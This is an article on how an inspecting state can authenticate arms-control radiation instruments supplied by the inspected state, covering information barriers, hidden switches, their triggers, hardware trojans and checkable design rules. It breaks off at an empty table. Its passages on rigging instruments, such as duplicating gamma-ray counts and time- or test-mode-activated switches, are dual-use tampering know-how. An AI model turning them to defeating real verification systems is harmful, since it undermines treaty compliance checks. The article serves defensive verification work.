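# Authenticating Verification Equipment Supplied by the Inspected State

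## Why an inspector may have to rely on the inspected state's instruments

To verify an arms agreement, one state checks what another has declared about its weapons, and the check often depends on an instrument reading. When the inspected object is secret, as a nuclear warhead is, the inspected state will usually want to build the instrument itself, or at least be the last to handle it before use. The inspecting state then needs to establish that the instrument gives accurate readings and has no hidden function that would let the inspected state force a false result. Arms control specialists call this process authentication. They call the inspected state the host, and the inspecting state the inspector or, in much of the nuclear literature, the monitoring party.

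Inspectors have so far mostly avoided this difficulty because treaties count warheads indirectly, through the delivery vehicles that carry them (Göttsche and Kirchner, 2014, *Measurement Techniques for Warhead Authentication with Attributes*). New START, the US–Russian treaty that expired in February 2026, allowed only simple neutron counts, which inspectors used mainly to confirm that an object was not nuclear (Vavrek, Zhou and colleagues, 2024, *Differential fuzz testing to detect tampering in sensor systems*). Under a treaty that limited all warheads, including those in storage, inspectors would have to inspect the warheads themselves, and Yan and Glaser think the next generation of disarmament agreements may require this.

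### An inspection behind an information barrier

Suppose the host's staff set down a sealed container in a storage vault, and the host has declared that the container holds the plutonium core of a dismantled warhead. A germanium detector, which records the energies of gamma rays, and a set of neutron counters stand beside it and feed a closed cabinet of electronics. The host's staff run the measurement. The inspectors watch, but they may not touch the system and cannot see its data. At the end, a light shows green if the object has passed and red if it has failed.

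Kouzes and Fuller (2001) of Pacific Northwest National Laboratory described roughly this generic system in *Authentication of Monitoring Systems for Non-Proliferation and Arms Control*. They had in mind a store that the United States was then building at Mayak in Russia for up to 50 tons of plutonium from dismantled Russian weapons. Their laboratory led the team responsible for authenticating the store's monitoring equipment.

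When two sides assay waste or spent fuel, they can look at the same data because the data are not sensitive, as MacArthur, Hauck and Thron (2012) point out in *Simultaneous Authentication and Certification of Arms-Control Measurement Systems*. Radiation from a warhead part reveals far more. Its gamma-ray spectrum, which records how many rays arrive at each energy, depends on the material and its form and configuration. Fuller writes in *Verification on the Road to Zero* (2010) that any host would treat such a spectrum as classified. Russia keeps even the isotopic composition of its plutonium secret. The inspector also has a legal reason not to look at such data, since the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty forbids nuclear-weapon states to help others acquire nuclear weapons and forbids the others to seek that help.

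The instrument therefore needs an information barrier, which is the hardware, software and procedures that process the secret data and show the inspector only an agreed result. MacArthur (2000) described the barrier as a series of nested shells around the secret data and warned against mistaking the shielded cabinet for the whole barrier. Several layers have to fail before anything leaks. In the system that Kouzes and Fuller describe, a watchdog circuit shuts everything down and purges the data if, for example, someone opens the equipment while a secret item is present. The enclosure also blocks outside signals, which makes it harder for the host to send the instrument a covert command. The inspector never sees the data, but the design allows the inspector to know every step by which the electronics turn them into a red or green light.

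The information barrier that protects the host's secrets also hides from the inspector nearly everything that could confirm the host's declaration. *Information barriers* (2001), by the American specialists who led the government's Information Barrier Working Group, formed in January 1999, gives the US position that protecting warhead design secrets is "paramount" and overrides the inspector's need for confidence in the measurement, unless the two states have agreed to share those secrets. An inspector should expect a nuclear-armed host to set the same priority in negotiations.

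### Attribute and template measurements

The electronics behind the barrier can assess an item by either of two methods. In an attribute measurement, the two states agree beforehand on properties that a warhead or its core should have and set a threshold for each numerical one. Fuller lists the usual candidates, which include the presence of plutonium-239 or uranium-235, metal rather than oxide, a symmetric configuration rather than rubble, a mass above some number of kilograms, and a ratio of plutonium-240 to plutonium-239 below, say, 0.10. The threshold protects the secret because the inspector learns only that the mass exceeds the agreed figure, though the instrument may measure it quite closely.

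A low mass threshold reveals little about an object, but passing it also proves little. Göttsche and Kirchner report that at least one project set the plutonium threshold at 500 grams. Little has been published about the reasons, but they suspect the designers wanted a genuine warhead to pass even if undeclared shielding absorbed part of its radiation. According to MacArthur and colleagues, the objects that such systems measure contain several kilograms of material. A host could therefore pass the mass check with a fraction of the plutonium and keep the rest, without tampering with the instrument.

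A template measurement compares the object with a trusted reference item of the same type. The whole reading serves as a fingerprint, so the software only has to decide whether two readings match, not interpret them. Fuller describes a US campaign at the Pantex weapons plant in the late 1990s, in which teams measured more than 30 warheads and nuclear components. They could clearly distinguish the five warhead types they examined. They could also distinguish seven types of pit (the core of a weapon's first stage), except for two very similar all-plutonium ones. Identifying an individual warhead among others of its type was very difficult because manufacturers work to such close tolerances. Fuller adds that nobody has shown that attributes can also distinguish warhead types, which matters if a treaty limits particular types.

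To use templates, someone has to establish that the reference item is genuine. Fuller proposes that inspectors choose several warheads at random from deployed missiles and watch their removal, since a deployed missile is fairly certain to carry a real warhead. The stored reference data then need protection against alteration for years. If a genuine warhead fails to match because of a manufacturing quirk, the host may know why but be unable to explain without revealing a design feature.

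The attribute and template methods both leave the inspector dependent on the equipment in the cabinet. If the system shows a green light for any object placed in front of it, even the best choice of attributes or a perfect template is useless.

### Authentication and certification

Each side therefore runs its own check on the equipment. In authentication, the inspector seeks confidence that the instrument reports the true state of the object and hides no functions. In certification, the host assures itself that the instrument is safe to use in its facility and will not leak secrets. Certification usually involves several offices, since the people responsible for explosives or radiation safety are seldom the people who guard design information. Brotz, in *Trusting Embedded Hardware and Software in Treaty Verification Systems* (2019), argues that the two checks are much the same task at the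 level of the equipment, because each side wants to see that the instrument "exhibits the agreed functionality and has no additional functionality."

"Authentication" has different meanings in different communities. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civil nuclear material around the world, has typically used it for checking that data are valid, and "vulnerability assessment" for assurance about the equipment. In computing, it commonly means confirming a user's identity. Göttsche and Kirchner use "warhead authentication" for the measurement that tests whether an object is a warhead. In the American usage, which is the most common in the literature on warhead inspection equipment, authentication applies to the instrument.

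Certification and authentication can interfere with each other. Certification may require intrusive access to the equipment, perhaps with no inspector in the room, and Vavrek and colleagues call it "a prime opportunity for tampering". MacArthur and colleagues observe that the host demands total confidence in certification, while the inspector has to settle for "appropriate" confidence in authentication. They think this imbalance is reduced because most such treaties are reciprocal, so a host that exploits its position will be the inspector on the next visit, and because either side can veto a design that does not meet its needs.

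A sceptical negotiator might, with some justification, give little weight to either reciprocity or the inspector's veto. Reciprocity restrains a host that expects to be caught, but much less one that is confident its hidden switch won't be found. It does nothing in a multilateral treaty where some inspecting states have no warheads to show. An inspector who uses the veto may end up with no measurement. MacArthur and colleagues also assume that both states are committed to the agreement, and set aside the case where one is not. Vavrek and colleagues instead assume a host with the resources of a whole state, a motive to keep a secret stockpile and physical access to the equipment. This host can defeat most seals, locks and passwords without leaving a trace. An inspector has to plan for such a host, even if the actual one turns out to be honest. An honest host also loses from a faulty instrument,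 because it wants credit for the warheads it has given up.

### Who supplies the instrument

Kouzes and Fuller consider it most likely that the host will supply the equipment for inspecting sensitive items. The host designs, builds and certifies the system, then gives the inspector an opportunity to authenticate it, which MacArthur and colleagues describe as "often very constrained". Their example is a system that the United States demonstrated to a Russian audience at Los Alamos in August 2000. Because the host knows every component, it can be sure that none of them records a spectrum for another party. But the inspector receives a finished machine from the one party with a reason to falsify its result.

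In IAEA safeguards, the inspecting body usually designs, builds and authenticates the equipment, and the host certifies it afterwards. This gives the inspector an advantage, but near a weapon the host has to worry about what MacArthur and colleagues call a black box, meaning any part of the design that it does not fully understand and that might store or transmit what the detector picks up. The inspector would also soon lose the advantage. Under New START, even equipment that the inspector had brought spent time in the host's hands before use. Fuller expects that an instrument that has measured a host's secret items would very likely have to stay in the host's country, so the inspector could not take it home to look for tampering.

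The two states can also build the system together, agreeing on the design, sharing as much of the fabrication and testing as they can, and each keeping an identical "gold copy" for comparison. The Russian-built AVNG, a system for measuring plutonium, partly demonstrated the idea. Building the system together removes many suspicions about its design because both sides know the machine well. But each side will still insist on the final private inspection, the host to check that nobody has added a transmitter and the inspector to check that nobody has added a switch, and only one of them can have it. MacArthur and colleagues propose that the host certify several identical units and that the inspector then choose at random which one to use and which to take away for study.

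Brotz would define the supplier as whoever last had sole control of the equipment, regardless of who bought it. If the host buys a commercial detector and has it ready before the inspectors arrive, the detector counts as host-supplied, whoever manufactured it. Fuller reads "host supply" the same way and applies the term even to jointly developed systems. On this definition, the arrangements differ much less where weapon secrets are at stake, because the host will want the last private access to the equipment in all of them.

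Some recent designs try to divide the instrument between the two sides. *An Architectural Approach to Authentication and Certification of Arms Control Equipment* (Benz and Tolk, 2018) proposed an architecture in which one side supplies a module that the other can still trust. *Improving Trust in Information Barriers through Separate Provisioning of Hardware and Firmware* (Brotz, Polack and colleagues, 2024) goes further. The host provides the hardware that handles the secret data, the inspector provides the firmware that runs on it, and each side receives the result on its own separate electronics. The host has then made the hardware that might leak its secrets, and the inspector has written the code that might give false results, but the inspector must still ask whether the host's hardware runs that code faithfully.

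### The four tenets and the cost of confidence

American agencies took up these questions formally in September 2000, when the Departments of Energy and Defense set up a joint Authentication Task Force, with working groups on procedures, hardware, software and policy. Kouzes, Bratcher and colleagues (2001), in *Authentication Procedures*, reported for the procedures group. They gave four basic tenets. A measurement system should be

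1. designed for correct operation,
2. assembled as designed,
3. functioning as designed, and
4. free of hidden features that would let it pass material inconsistent with the declaration.

An honest but careless builder could break any of the first three tenets, and ordinary engineering checks catch many such mistakes. The last tenet concerns a dishonest builder, for whom ordinary checks are not enough. Geelhood (2001), also at Pacific Northwest, pointed out that functional testing alone would miss a feature that waits for an outside trigger, unless someone compels the host to supply it.

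Kouzes and colleagues also sketched a curve relating confidence to cost. As the inspector demands more confidence, cost and time grow more than proportionally, and confidence "can approach, but not reach, 100%" however much the inspector spends. The curve is conceptual and not based on measurements, so a negotiator cannot use it to tell where the steep part begins. The upper limit is still plausible, because a search that finds no hidden feature may have missed one.

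The task force's specialists left policymakers to decide how much confidence is enough if certainty is out of reach. To help them, Kouzes and Fuller adapted the Common Criteria, an international standard for evaluating the security of computer products, into five Authentication Assurance Levels numbered 0 to 4. Level 1 is the minimum for any monitoring equipment, level 3 is preferred, and level 4 is the highest they considered economically possible. The procedures group recommended that the inspector begin by asking how the host might fool the equipment, how likely it is to try each method, and what consequences it would face if caught. The group advised keeping the answers and the decision on how much checking to do private, because a host that does not know all the inspector's methods has more reason to fear being caught.

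None of this was a proven procedure. Nine years later, Fuller still called authentication the major unresolved issue with information barriers, and in 2024 Vavrek and colleagues described it as an open problem.

### The order of the inspector's work

Authentication begins with design, which Kouzes and colleagues consider the most important stage because early choices determine whether later checks will be easy or nearly impossible. They would choose an older, slower processor over a powerful new one with many features the measurement does not need, because each extra feature must also be examined.

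The inspector checks the finished equipment against its documentation by comparing circuit boards with drawings and photographs, and by rebuilding the software from its source code to confirm that the installed version is identical. The inspector then tests the equipment on radiation sources whose contents are not secret and which the inspector has measured independently. During these tests the system can run in an open mode that displays its data, but when it measures a secret item it runs in a secure mode that shows only pass or fail.

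The inspector has to keep custody of the equipment throughout its life. Between visits, the instrument, its spare parts and its test sources stay in the host's building under seals and cameras, which the inspector checks on return. If the seals or the video raise doubts, or if anyone has repaired or upgraded the system in the meantime, the inspector has to authenticate it again.

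## What a hidden switch is and where it can sit

These seals, cameras and repeated checks guard mainly against a hidden switch, a concealed function that lets the host force a false result when it chooses. *Authentication and Certification Approaches for Information Barriers* (Tolk, 2007) defines it as a function that lets equipment perform correctly during testing but give altered results during actual use. A switch consists of a trigger, which is the signal or condition that activates it, and the change it then makes to the measurement. The instrument works properly until the trigger occurs.

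### The shell game

Suppose a treaty obliges the host to dismantle 100 warheads. The host presents 100 sealed containers, of which 80 hold real warheads and 20 hold decoys. It leaves the switch off for the real warheads, and the instrument correctly shows green. It then turns the switch on for the decoys so that they also show green. The inspectors see all 100 objects sent for dismantlement, while 20 real warheads stay in storage and no longer appear in the accounts. *Quantifying Privacy in Nuclear Warhead Authentication Protocols* (2018) describes the same fraud, in which a state dismantles "hoax objects" and keeps its real warheads in a secret reserve.

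Pitts (2009), in *Challenge Measurements for Authentication*, called this a shell game, after the street trick in which the player never finds the pea under the shuffled cups. Inspectors who could see the gamma-ray spectrum would notice that an empty decoy lacked the gamma rays of plutonium. But "the information barrier protects the switch," as Pitts put it, because inspectors see only a light, and a forced green looks the same as a genuine one.

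The decoy can contain fissile material. Vavrek and colleagues describe a host that removes 10% of the fissile material from each weapon and plants code that duplicates a random 10% of the gamma rays the detector records. If the gamma rays fall in proportion to the material, the instrument registers 90% of the normal count plus a tenth of that, or 99%. The missing 1% is about the size of the chance variation in a measurement of 10,000 gamma rays. A host that did this to 1,000 weapons would keep as much fissile material as 100 weapons contain.

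Similar deception is possible in the storage vault. In *Design Guidelines for Authenticable Systems*, Geelhood, Hansen and colleagues (2001) listed ways a host could move containers in the Mayak store while American inspectors were away. It could cut the power until the batteries ran out, put a poster of a normal scene in front of a camera, or use a camera with a hidden switch that replays the normal scene. A switch can therefore be hidden in any device the inspector relies on for information, including the cameras that guard the instrument. They also noted that if the inspector cannot establish that an instrument is credible, trusting the host's declaration about the containers would be much cheaper than building the instrument and then trusting the host's declaration about that.

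### Where a switch could act along the measurement chain

The detector turns radiation into electrical pulses, and the simplest way to cheat at this stage is to add pulses that the object did not cause. Helium-3 tubes, which count neutrons, have sometimes reacted to radio and radar emissions, so a transmitter near the tubes might raise the neutron count and make the object appear to contain more plutonium. Plutonium in the next room could do the same. Neither method requires changing the electronics, so an inspector who examined every circuit board would find nothing. The evidence would be a counter that responds to a radio source, or a background count that is too high.

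Some designs also place a variable aperture in front of the gamma-ray detector to limit the count rate. The software must then correct for the aperture's size, and Geelhood and colleagues regarded a false correction as "an obvious method of cheating on the mass." Measuring one known source at several aperture sizes would expose a false correction, because the calculated mass would change with the size.

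The power supply matters because the voltage on the detector affects the size of its pulses. Vavrek and colleagues point out that a change in voltage or amplifier gain can alter the total count by pushing part of the spectrum outside the range that the electronics record. A voltmeter would detect a switch that slightly changed the voltage, as would a check of the gamma-ray peaks, which would move away from their proper energies. Some models of the battery unit that keeps the system running in a power cut can exchange data with the computer, so a trigger could reach the computer through them. The guidelines therefore recommend a "dumb" unit that cannot exchange data.

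A switch could also sit in the signal electronics, particularly the multichannel analyser, which sorts pulses by energy and builds the spectrum. The switch could alter a few chosen channels or replace the whole spectrum with a stored one, perhaps recorded earlier from a real warhead. A stored spectrum occupies memory, so Geelhood and colleagues want the analyser to clear all its memory buffers before each measurement. A replayed spectrum would also match the original to the last count, which two real measurements would almost never do because radioactive decay is random. But noticing the match would require comparing the two spectra, which the barrier prevents.

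The intervals between real gamma rays follow an exponential distribution. Code that duplicates gamma rays disturbs this pattern unless it also adjusts the copies' arrival times, which takes extra computing. Deleting gamma rays at random preserves the pattern, so a fraud that lowers a count is harder to detect than one that raises it.

A hidden switch in the processor, its firmware or the analysis software can change almost anything, including the agreed threshold, the calculated mass and the final verdict. Geelhood and colleagues consider software in programmable memory chips especially vulnerable, because the host can modify it to pass items when a trigger arrives. The chip's contents would then differ from the inspector's trusted copy, although the chip may look the same from outside.

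A matching copy of the main program does not rule out a hidden switch. In their demonstration, Vavrek and colleagues left the analysis program alone and used a hidden script to replace two routines in a widely used software library that the program calls, so a check of the program's own code would have found nothing wrong. A corrupted compiler, the tool that turns source code into machine instructions, can also add a switch that appears nowhere in the source code.

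A switch at the end of the chain needs to change only the signal that lights the green lamp. The American demonstration system of 2000 held the result in a separate hardware circuit, intended to make the display less vulnerable to software changes. Geelhood and colleagues found that either the software that computed the verdict or the firmware on an interface card could easily subvert this circuit. They also warned that any screen the host supplies for tests on unclassified sources could show false calibration data from a prepared script. Inspectors could catch this by connecting their own screen.

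The last item is the radioactive reference source, which is outside the instrument but determines whether its calibration is right. Suppose the source is labeled 100 units, but the host has substituted one of 90. The instrument will be calibrated to read 90 as 100, so it will overstate every real item by about 11%, even though nobody has touched its electronics or software. An independent measurement of the source would reveal the substitution. *Defining the Questions* (Hauck, MacArthur and colleagues, 2010) therefore insists that the inspector keep the test sources under the same continuous guard as the instrument.

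Much of this evidence may be unavailable when the inspector wants it. Used equipment will probably stay in the host's country, as Fuller expected, and Hauck and colleagues assume that the inspector may not analyse it there either. Vavrek and colleagues add that malicious code might delete itself after the measurement. The inspector therefore has the best chance of finding a switch in the electronics or software before the instrument measures its first secret item.

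### What can trigger a switch

The simplest trigger is time. The host knows when the inspection will take place, so in one demonstration Vavrek and colleagues wrote code that acted only if the system clock showed a time between 2 and 3 pm on the agreed Friday. No enclosure can block this trigger, because the clock is inside. The inspector can still make it risky to use by measuring items in a random order and including unclassified test items, two procedures listed in *AVNG authentication features* (2010). If a test item that everyone knows should fail is measured during the switch's time window, the instrument will show a green light for it.

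An outside signal could arrive by radio, light or sound, or through an otherwise unused connector. The shielded enclosure is most useful against this kind of trigger. Geelhood and colleagues would test how much it weakens radio signals and put tamper-indicating devices on it. They would also wire each unused connector line to a fixed value so that it cannot carry a message.

The host's operator could also signal in plain view of the inspectors, for example by how long they hold down a button or how long they pause between two presses. A simple circuit can prevent the first by recording only that the button was pressed. The inspection protocol has to prevent the second by fixing the order of the presses and the intervals between them. Any keyboard used for tests should be removed before the secret measurement begins.

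The inspector's own actions can also trigger a hidden switch. If the processor can detect that the inspector has put the system in open mode for a test, the host can program it to be accurate then and to cheat in secure mode. Geelhood and colleagues therefore require a design in which the system cannot sense which mode it is in. Vavrek and colleagues cite the Volkswagen diesel scandal as a precedent. Volkswagen's engine software detected the conditions of an official emissions test and reduced emissions only then.

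The hardest trigger to block is the item's own radiation, because the instrument exists to measure it. Geelhood and colleagues give a container's bar code and weight as examples of other triggers, but designers can keep those data away from the processor that judges the radiation. In a second demonstration by Vavrek and colleagues, the code identified the hoax object when the total count differed from an expected value by a prearranged amount, then added or removed gamma rays to correct the total. Vavrek and colleagues also describe a more advanced switch that would act only when the spectrum showed weapons-grade uranium or plutonium, so tests with caesium-137, a common laboratory source, would never activate it.

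### Why ordinary testing can miss a switch

A functional test places a known source in front of the detector and checks the reading. *Introduction to Methods Demonstrations for Authentication* (Kouzes, Hansen and Pitts, 2002) says that such a test shows correct operation only for a limited set of conditions. The host can choose a trigger outside that set, so these tests find a switch only if the host has to reveal its trigger, as Geelhood warned.

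An inspector could not practically find a 64-bit trigger by trying every possible value. There are 2⁶⁴ values, or about 1.8 × 10¹⁹, and testing them all at one million per second would take roughly 585,000 years. The average search would take about 292,000 years. Even that speed is unrealistic if each trial requires a radiation measurement. At 30 seconds per measurement, testing all 65,536 values of a 16-bit trigger would take nearly 23 days of continuous running.

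These figures apply only if the instrument has an input through which someone could enter such a number. Some triggers are far easier to find. Suppose the switch acts during one hour of the week and the inspector can set the clock to any time. Each randomly chosen setting has a 1 in 168 chance of falling within that hour, so about 500 trials give a 95% chance of hitting it at least once. At 30 seconds each, the trials take a little over four hours. Removing inputs therefore helps the inspector more than running tests faster. An instrument with one button, no spare connectors and a good shield leaves the host few ways to deliver a long code.

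To find a switch, the inspector has to trigger it and notice its effect. A switch that turns a red result green has no visible effect on an object that would have passed anyway, so some tests must use objects that ought to fail. Engineers have since proposed two further methods: challenge measurements, which are designed to expose a switch, and fuzz testing, which feeds the system random settings and compares its output with an earlier record. Neither can prove that no switch exists. *Experimental demonstration of an isotope-sensitive warhead verification technique using nuclear resonance fluorescence* (2017) concludes that the absence of hidden functions in an electronic or software barrier "may never be satisfactorily proven."

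### Hardware trojans

When the switch is a malicious change to a circuit or chip, engineers call it a hardware trojan. It can enter at four stages, the first of which is design. NIST, the American standards institute, lists the insertion of malicious features during design as a hardware vulnerability. A trojan added during design is part of the plans, so every finished copy contains it. The inspector cannot expect the host's general description of the system to mention it.

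A manufacturer can depart from a chip's approved design during fabrication. Geelhood and colleagues worried most about custom chips made for one purpose, because the host might obtain two versions that looked identical but worked differently. They saw no clear way to determine a chip's function after fabrication. Physical inspection may not reveal a change either, because inspectors still cannot completely examine digital hardware with features smaller than a thousandth of a millimetre, according to *Warhead Verification with Neutron Beams and Electric Cryptography* (2026).

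During assembly, someone can fit a counterfeit or relabelled part to a sound circuit board. Geelhood and colleagues therefore want the original maker's name and part number to remain visible on every chip. Tolk recommends buying parts anonymously where possible, so that an adversary does not know which ones to alter before the sale. This works for mass-market components but not for a chip that only the host orders.

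The last stage is later handling, meaning everything after the inspector approves the equipment. Kouzes and his co-authors note that someone can easily reprogram or replace a programmable chip, and that the altered device looks the same but works very differently. Hauck and colleagues describe a cruder method, in which the host's staff use a distraction to swap the unit the inspector has just selected.

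Which checks can work depends on when the trojan was inserted. If it is in the design, comparing two of the host's units will show no difference, and the inspector has to understand the circuit itself. If the host altered a single unit later, that unit will differ from a trusted copy, but studying another unit at home will not reveal the trojan.

### What the host has that a hacker lacks

A host that supplies the instrument has advantages over an ordinary hacker, who usually attacks someone else's system from a distance, with limited money and an incomplete picture of how it works. The host wrote the instrument's documentation and can practise on identical copies. It also controls the building, the electricity and the staff, and decides which object stands in front of the detector and when, so it can arrange the trigger and the decoy together. These advantages add to the state resources,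 motive and physical access that Vavrek and colleagues assume.

The host has such access even when the inspector brings the equipment. According to Vavrek and colleagues, New START required the inspecting side to send its equipment, or copies of it, to the host country 30 days before an inspection. With an inspector present, the host could spend up to eight hours examining the units chosen for use and could partly take them apart. Between uses, the equipment stayed in a building the host controlled. A system that could assess a warhead would be more complex than New START's neutron counters and would give the host more places to hide a change.

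Nobody knows how often a host would use these advantages because, according to *Warhead Verification with Neutron Beams and Electric Cryptography*, no state has yet tried to confirm the dismantlement of another's nuclear weapons under an arms control agreement. Unlike an anonymous hacker, the host also risks being identified, since inspectors who find a switch know who had custody of the instrument. But the host's government may not be responsible. Geelhood and colleagues considered two threats at Mayak realistic, a large diversion by the state and the theft of one to ten containers by well-placed insiders. A host caught with a rigged instrument could blame such insiders, and the inspector might be unable to disprove this.

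## Designing equipment that can be checked

A designer can remove some of the host's advantages by leaving out parts that could hide a switch and inputs that could trigger it. American laboratories learned this partly from their own earlier systems, whose builders had concentrated on automating the measurement and protecting the host's secrets. Karpius and Williams of Los Alamos complained in *Designing Minimum Functionality Attribute Measurement Hardware* that most of these systems had "only approached authentication as an afterthought" and had run into serious practical problems as a result. The most detailed rules are still those Geelhood and colleagues wrote for the Mayak store.

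### The rules and the reasons for them

The instrument should do nothing except the agreed measurement. Karpius and Williams explain why in terms of a machine's states, which are the possible combinations of values in its memory and registers. A simple circuit may have only a handful of states, with one or two routes out of each, so an inspector can run it through all of them. A desktop computer has trillions, so tests will reach only a tiny fraction and can miss a switch hidden in the rest. Geelhood and colleagues therefore question every part that the measurement could do without. For example, the American demonstration system of 2000 had a video card to drive temporary screens, although the computer's ordinary serial port could have sent them the same text.

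The inspector also needs documents that cannot leave out a hidden feature. For software, Geelhood and colleagues regard the commented source code as the highest-level document of this kind, provided it matches the installed program. For hardware, they ask for circuit diagrams, board layout files and the purchase history of every component, down to the lot numbers. Buying software without its source code may save the builder a little money, but reconstructing the code then costs the inspector far more.

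Identical modules reduce the work because the inspector has to understand each type only once. If the instrument needs several computers, they should all be the same model and revision. Modules also let the inspector take away one board, perhaps chosen at random, for study. Karpius and Williams would ideally like an instrument that inspectors could carry home in a backpack. They concede that this is difficult for a system that measures both neutrons and gamma rays, so removable modules are the practical substitute.

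The inspector must be able to see the parts. Geelhood and colleagues want circuit boards with only two layers of conductors, one on each face, so that photographs of both sides show every connection. They rule out chips with contacts hidden underneath. They also rule out hand-wired boards, because tracing each wire with a meter would take up much of a short joint inspection. A laptop is a poor choice because it is densely packed and opening it may damage it. These restrictions put little burden on the builder, since the instrument does not have to be small.

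The software should run with little or no operating system. Geelhood and colleagues warn that corruption of a general-purpose system such as Windows would be "essentially undetectable" because of its complexity. They prefer a program that starts the computer without other software and runs directly from a write-once chip, so that nobody can modify it during loading.

Builders should disable any hardware that the measurement does not use, including spare connectors and spare memory. Spare memory could hold unexamined code or a stored spectrum, so the builder can fit memory of the right size or disconnect the lines that reach the unused part. Some chips accept a new program only when one line receives an unusually high voltage, and the circuit should make it visibly impossible to supply that voltage.

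The enclosure should block signals in both directions. The host wants this to prevent leaks, and the inspector wants it to keep out a remote trigger, so it is one of the few rules that serve both sides.

The host should not supply sealed black boxes. If a component could alter the result, the inspector must know how it processes the data under all circumstances. A commercial multichannel analyser usually fails this test because it contains its own processor and undisclosed software. Geelhood and colleagues suggest either building the analyser entirely from hardware or having the main computer build the spectrum.

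The demonstration system of 2000 shows how easily verification equipment can end up containing a black box. One of the system's computers passed data to the outside through an interface card with four serial ports and six digital ones. All ten ports were controlled by a field-programmable gate array (FPGA), a chip whose circuit the user defines by loading a program. The FPGA loaded its program from a replaceable memory chip each time the power came on. Nobody had provided a way to examine that program or to confirm that the right one was running.

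The rules can conflict. To confirm that the installed software matches a trusted copy, the inspector may want to type in a number and read back a result calculated from both the number and the software. That requires a text display and an input, which could also be used to send a trigger. In 2001 Geelhood and colleagues listed whether such extra connections are acceptable as an unresolved question.

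### Buying parts blind

Tolk's advice to buy parts anonymously is most useful for components that a manufacturer sells by the million, because an adversary would have to alter the whole production run or guess which units will go into the instrument.

A large market also lets the inspector buy the same part independently and compare it with the one supplied. Geelhood and colleagues were willing to waive their demand for source code on this basis. For example, they accepted a standard microprocessor with a built-in program that interprets other programs, because the program was part of the chip, the instrument's designer could not readily alter it without destroying the chip, and the inspector could compare the chip with one bought elsewhere. They suggested treating commercial compilers similarly, by buying a copy anonymously and comparing it byte for byte.

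Blind buying protects the inspector mainly against the seller. When the host supplies the instrument, it buys the parts, knows what they are for, and can alter or replace them after delivery. The inspector gains more by buying the parts or by keeping independently bought copies for comparison, but a comparison will not reveal a weakness the manufacturer built into every copy.

The argument also applies much better to components than to complete commercial instruments. Manufacturers add functions that the inspection does not need so that an instrument will suit as many customers as possible, and they keep the software secret. Karpius and Williams found that unused commercial hardware and software became a problem in the Next Generation Attribute Measurement System, a later American system that relied heavily on such products. They call the goals of profit and authentication "essentially completely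 at odds."

Sandia National Laboratories in the United States developed the neutron detector used under New START. In *A Modular Approach to Trusted System Design for Arms Control Treaty Verification* (2020), its specialists Polack, Brubaker and colleagues thought that simple commercial detection equipment might have been acceptable for sensitive measurements twenty years earlier. Most such equipment now has smartphone interfaces and wireless data transfer, which makes acceptance unlikely.

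### Minimum-function hardware and Sandia's modules

Karpius and Williams applied their rules to an instrument for checking plutonium mass and the ratio of plutonium-240 to plutonium-239. They planned to put nearly all the electronics on one board. For the neutrons, they would use a shift register, a circuit that holds incoming pulses briefly to count how many arrive close together. Neutrons from one fission arrive in such groups, and the plutonium mass can be calculated from the numbers of single, double and triple arrivals. Ordinary logic chips can do this counting without software.

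A processor still has to turn the three counts into a mass. Karpius and Williams tried to avoid the difficult arithmetic by calculating in advance which counts would be acceptable, but the resulting equations were no simpler. They therefore accepted a 32-bit processor that handles decimal fractions in hardware, and a small program that solves the equations and compares the answer with a fixed threshold.

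For the gamma rays, they started from a portable analyser that Los Alamos developed in the early 1990s and removed what they did not need. The ratio requires only the part of the spectrum between about 630 and 670 keV (thousand electronvolts, a unit of energy), where plutonium-240 produces a peak at 642 keV and plutonium-239 produces one at 646 keV. They would fix the analyser to 512 channels in that region and remove any means of changing its settings. On four sets of plutonium data, their short analysis program gave results comparable to those of FRAM, an established laboratory program. That supports the analysis method, but they had not built the board. The detectors and their first amplifiers also remained commercial units outside the design.

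Polack and colleagues wanted to avoid designing a new instrument for every possible treaty. They divided a radiation instrument into six kinds of module: power supply, detector, signal electronics, histogram builder, processor and output. Each module performs one simple function and contains its own controls, so an inspector can feed it a known input and check the output. Data flow in only one direction.

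One-way flow prevents a switch in the processor from changing the detector's voltage or amplifier gain. The histogram builder also sorts the pulses into a limited number of energy bins, so the processor never receives individual pulses. Physical switches or dials on the module set the boundaries between bins. Polack and colleagues hoped that this design would make an ordinary commercial processor less risky.

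However, the processor still calculates the verdict, so a switch inside it could turn a red result green without altering any other module. Limiting the number of energy bins may not prevent the processor from recognising a decoy either. Sandia's Trusted Radiation Identification System (TRIS), a template instrument, identifies items from only 16 bins, and a program altered to falsify results may be able to use the same 16 numbers to detect when to do so.

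The modular design offers a partial answer by letting the two sides supply alternating modules, so that each controls what goes into the other's modules and sees what comes out. Polack and colleagues say this works if inspectors have already verified what each module does, which leaves the processor as the hardest case. Modules can also save work. TRIS and a separate Sandia instrument for plutonium attributes could share authentication procedures because they used the same trusted processor.

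In 2020 the architecture was still a plan, and Polack and colleagues did not yet know how few bins the instruments could work with. Sandia National Laboratories' *Open Radiation Monitoring* (2021) continued the work with a design for the histogram builder. A separate Sandia prototype stores no spectrum. It gives each gamma-ray pulse a weight according to its energy and uses the weight to raise or lower a few running totals. It then compares the totals with those expected from weapons-grade plutonium or highly enriched uranium.

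### The Information Barrier Experimental

*Disarmament Hacking 2.0* describes an instrument that Kütt, Göttsche and Gläser built at Princeton, cheap enough for many people to copy and attack. The parts of the Information Barrier Experimental, or IBX, cost about $700. The most expensive were a small commercial computer board called the Red Pitaya, at $260, and a high-voltage module, at $140 to $220. They published the software and the design of the second circuit board, which they made themselves.

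The IBX compares an item's gamma-ray spectrum with a stored template. In a test by Kütt and colleagues, a cobalt-60 source stood in for the genuine item. The same source with a little caesium-137 nearby, which added about 7% to the total count, stood in for the false one. They made 50 one-minute measurements of each. Their measure of difference from the template averaged 0.004 for the genuine item and 0.016 for the false one, each with an uncertainty of 0.003. They set the pass threshold at 0.010. This differs from each average by only twice the uncertainty, so a real inspection would probably need longer measurements.

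The IBX breaks several of the rules. The comparison takes five lines of code, but those lines run on a full Linux operating system on a board with 512 megabytes of memory. The Red Pitaya's hardware design is not entirely public either. Kütt and colleagues intended the IBX as a common platform on which specialists from different fields could look for weaknesses and compare methods, not as a device for inspecting secret items.

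An open design lets outsiders find mistakes and deliberate flaws that two negotiating teams might miss. It does not prove that the unit in the storage vault matches the published design, because the host could have altered that unit.

### Computers built on vintage processors

In *Vintage electronics for trusted radiation measurements and verified dismantlement of nuclear weapons* (2019), Kütt and Glaser compared the processors in several information barriers and argued that most earlier projects had praised simplicity without achieving it.

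| System | Processor | Clock speed | Operating system |
|---|---|---|---|
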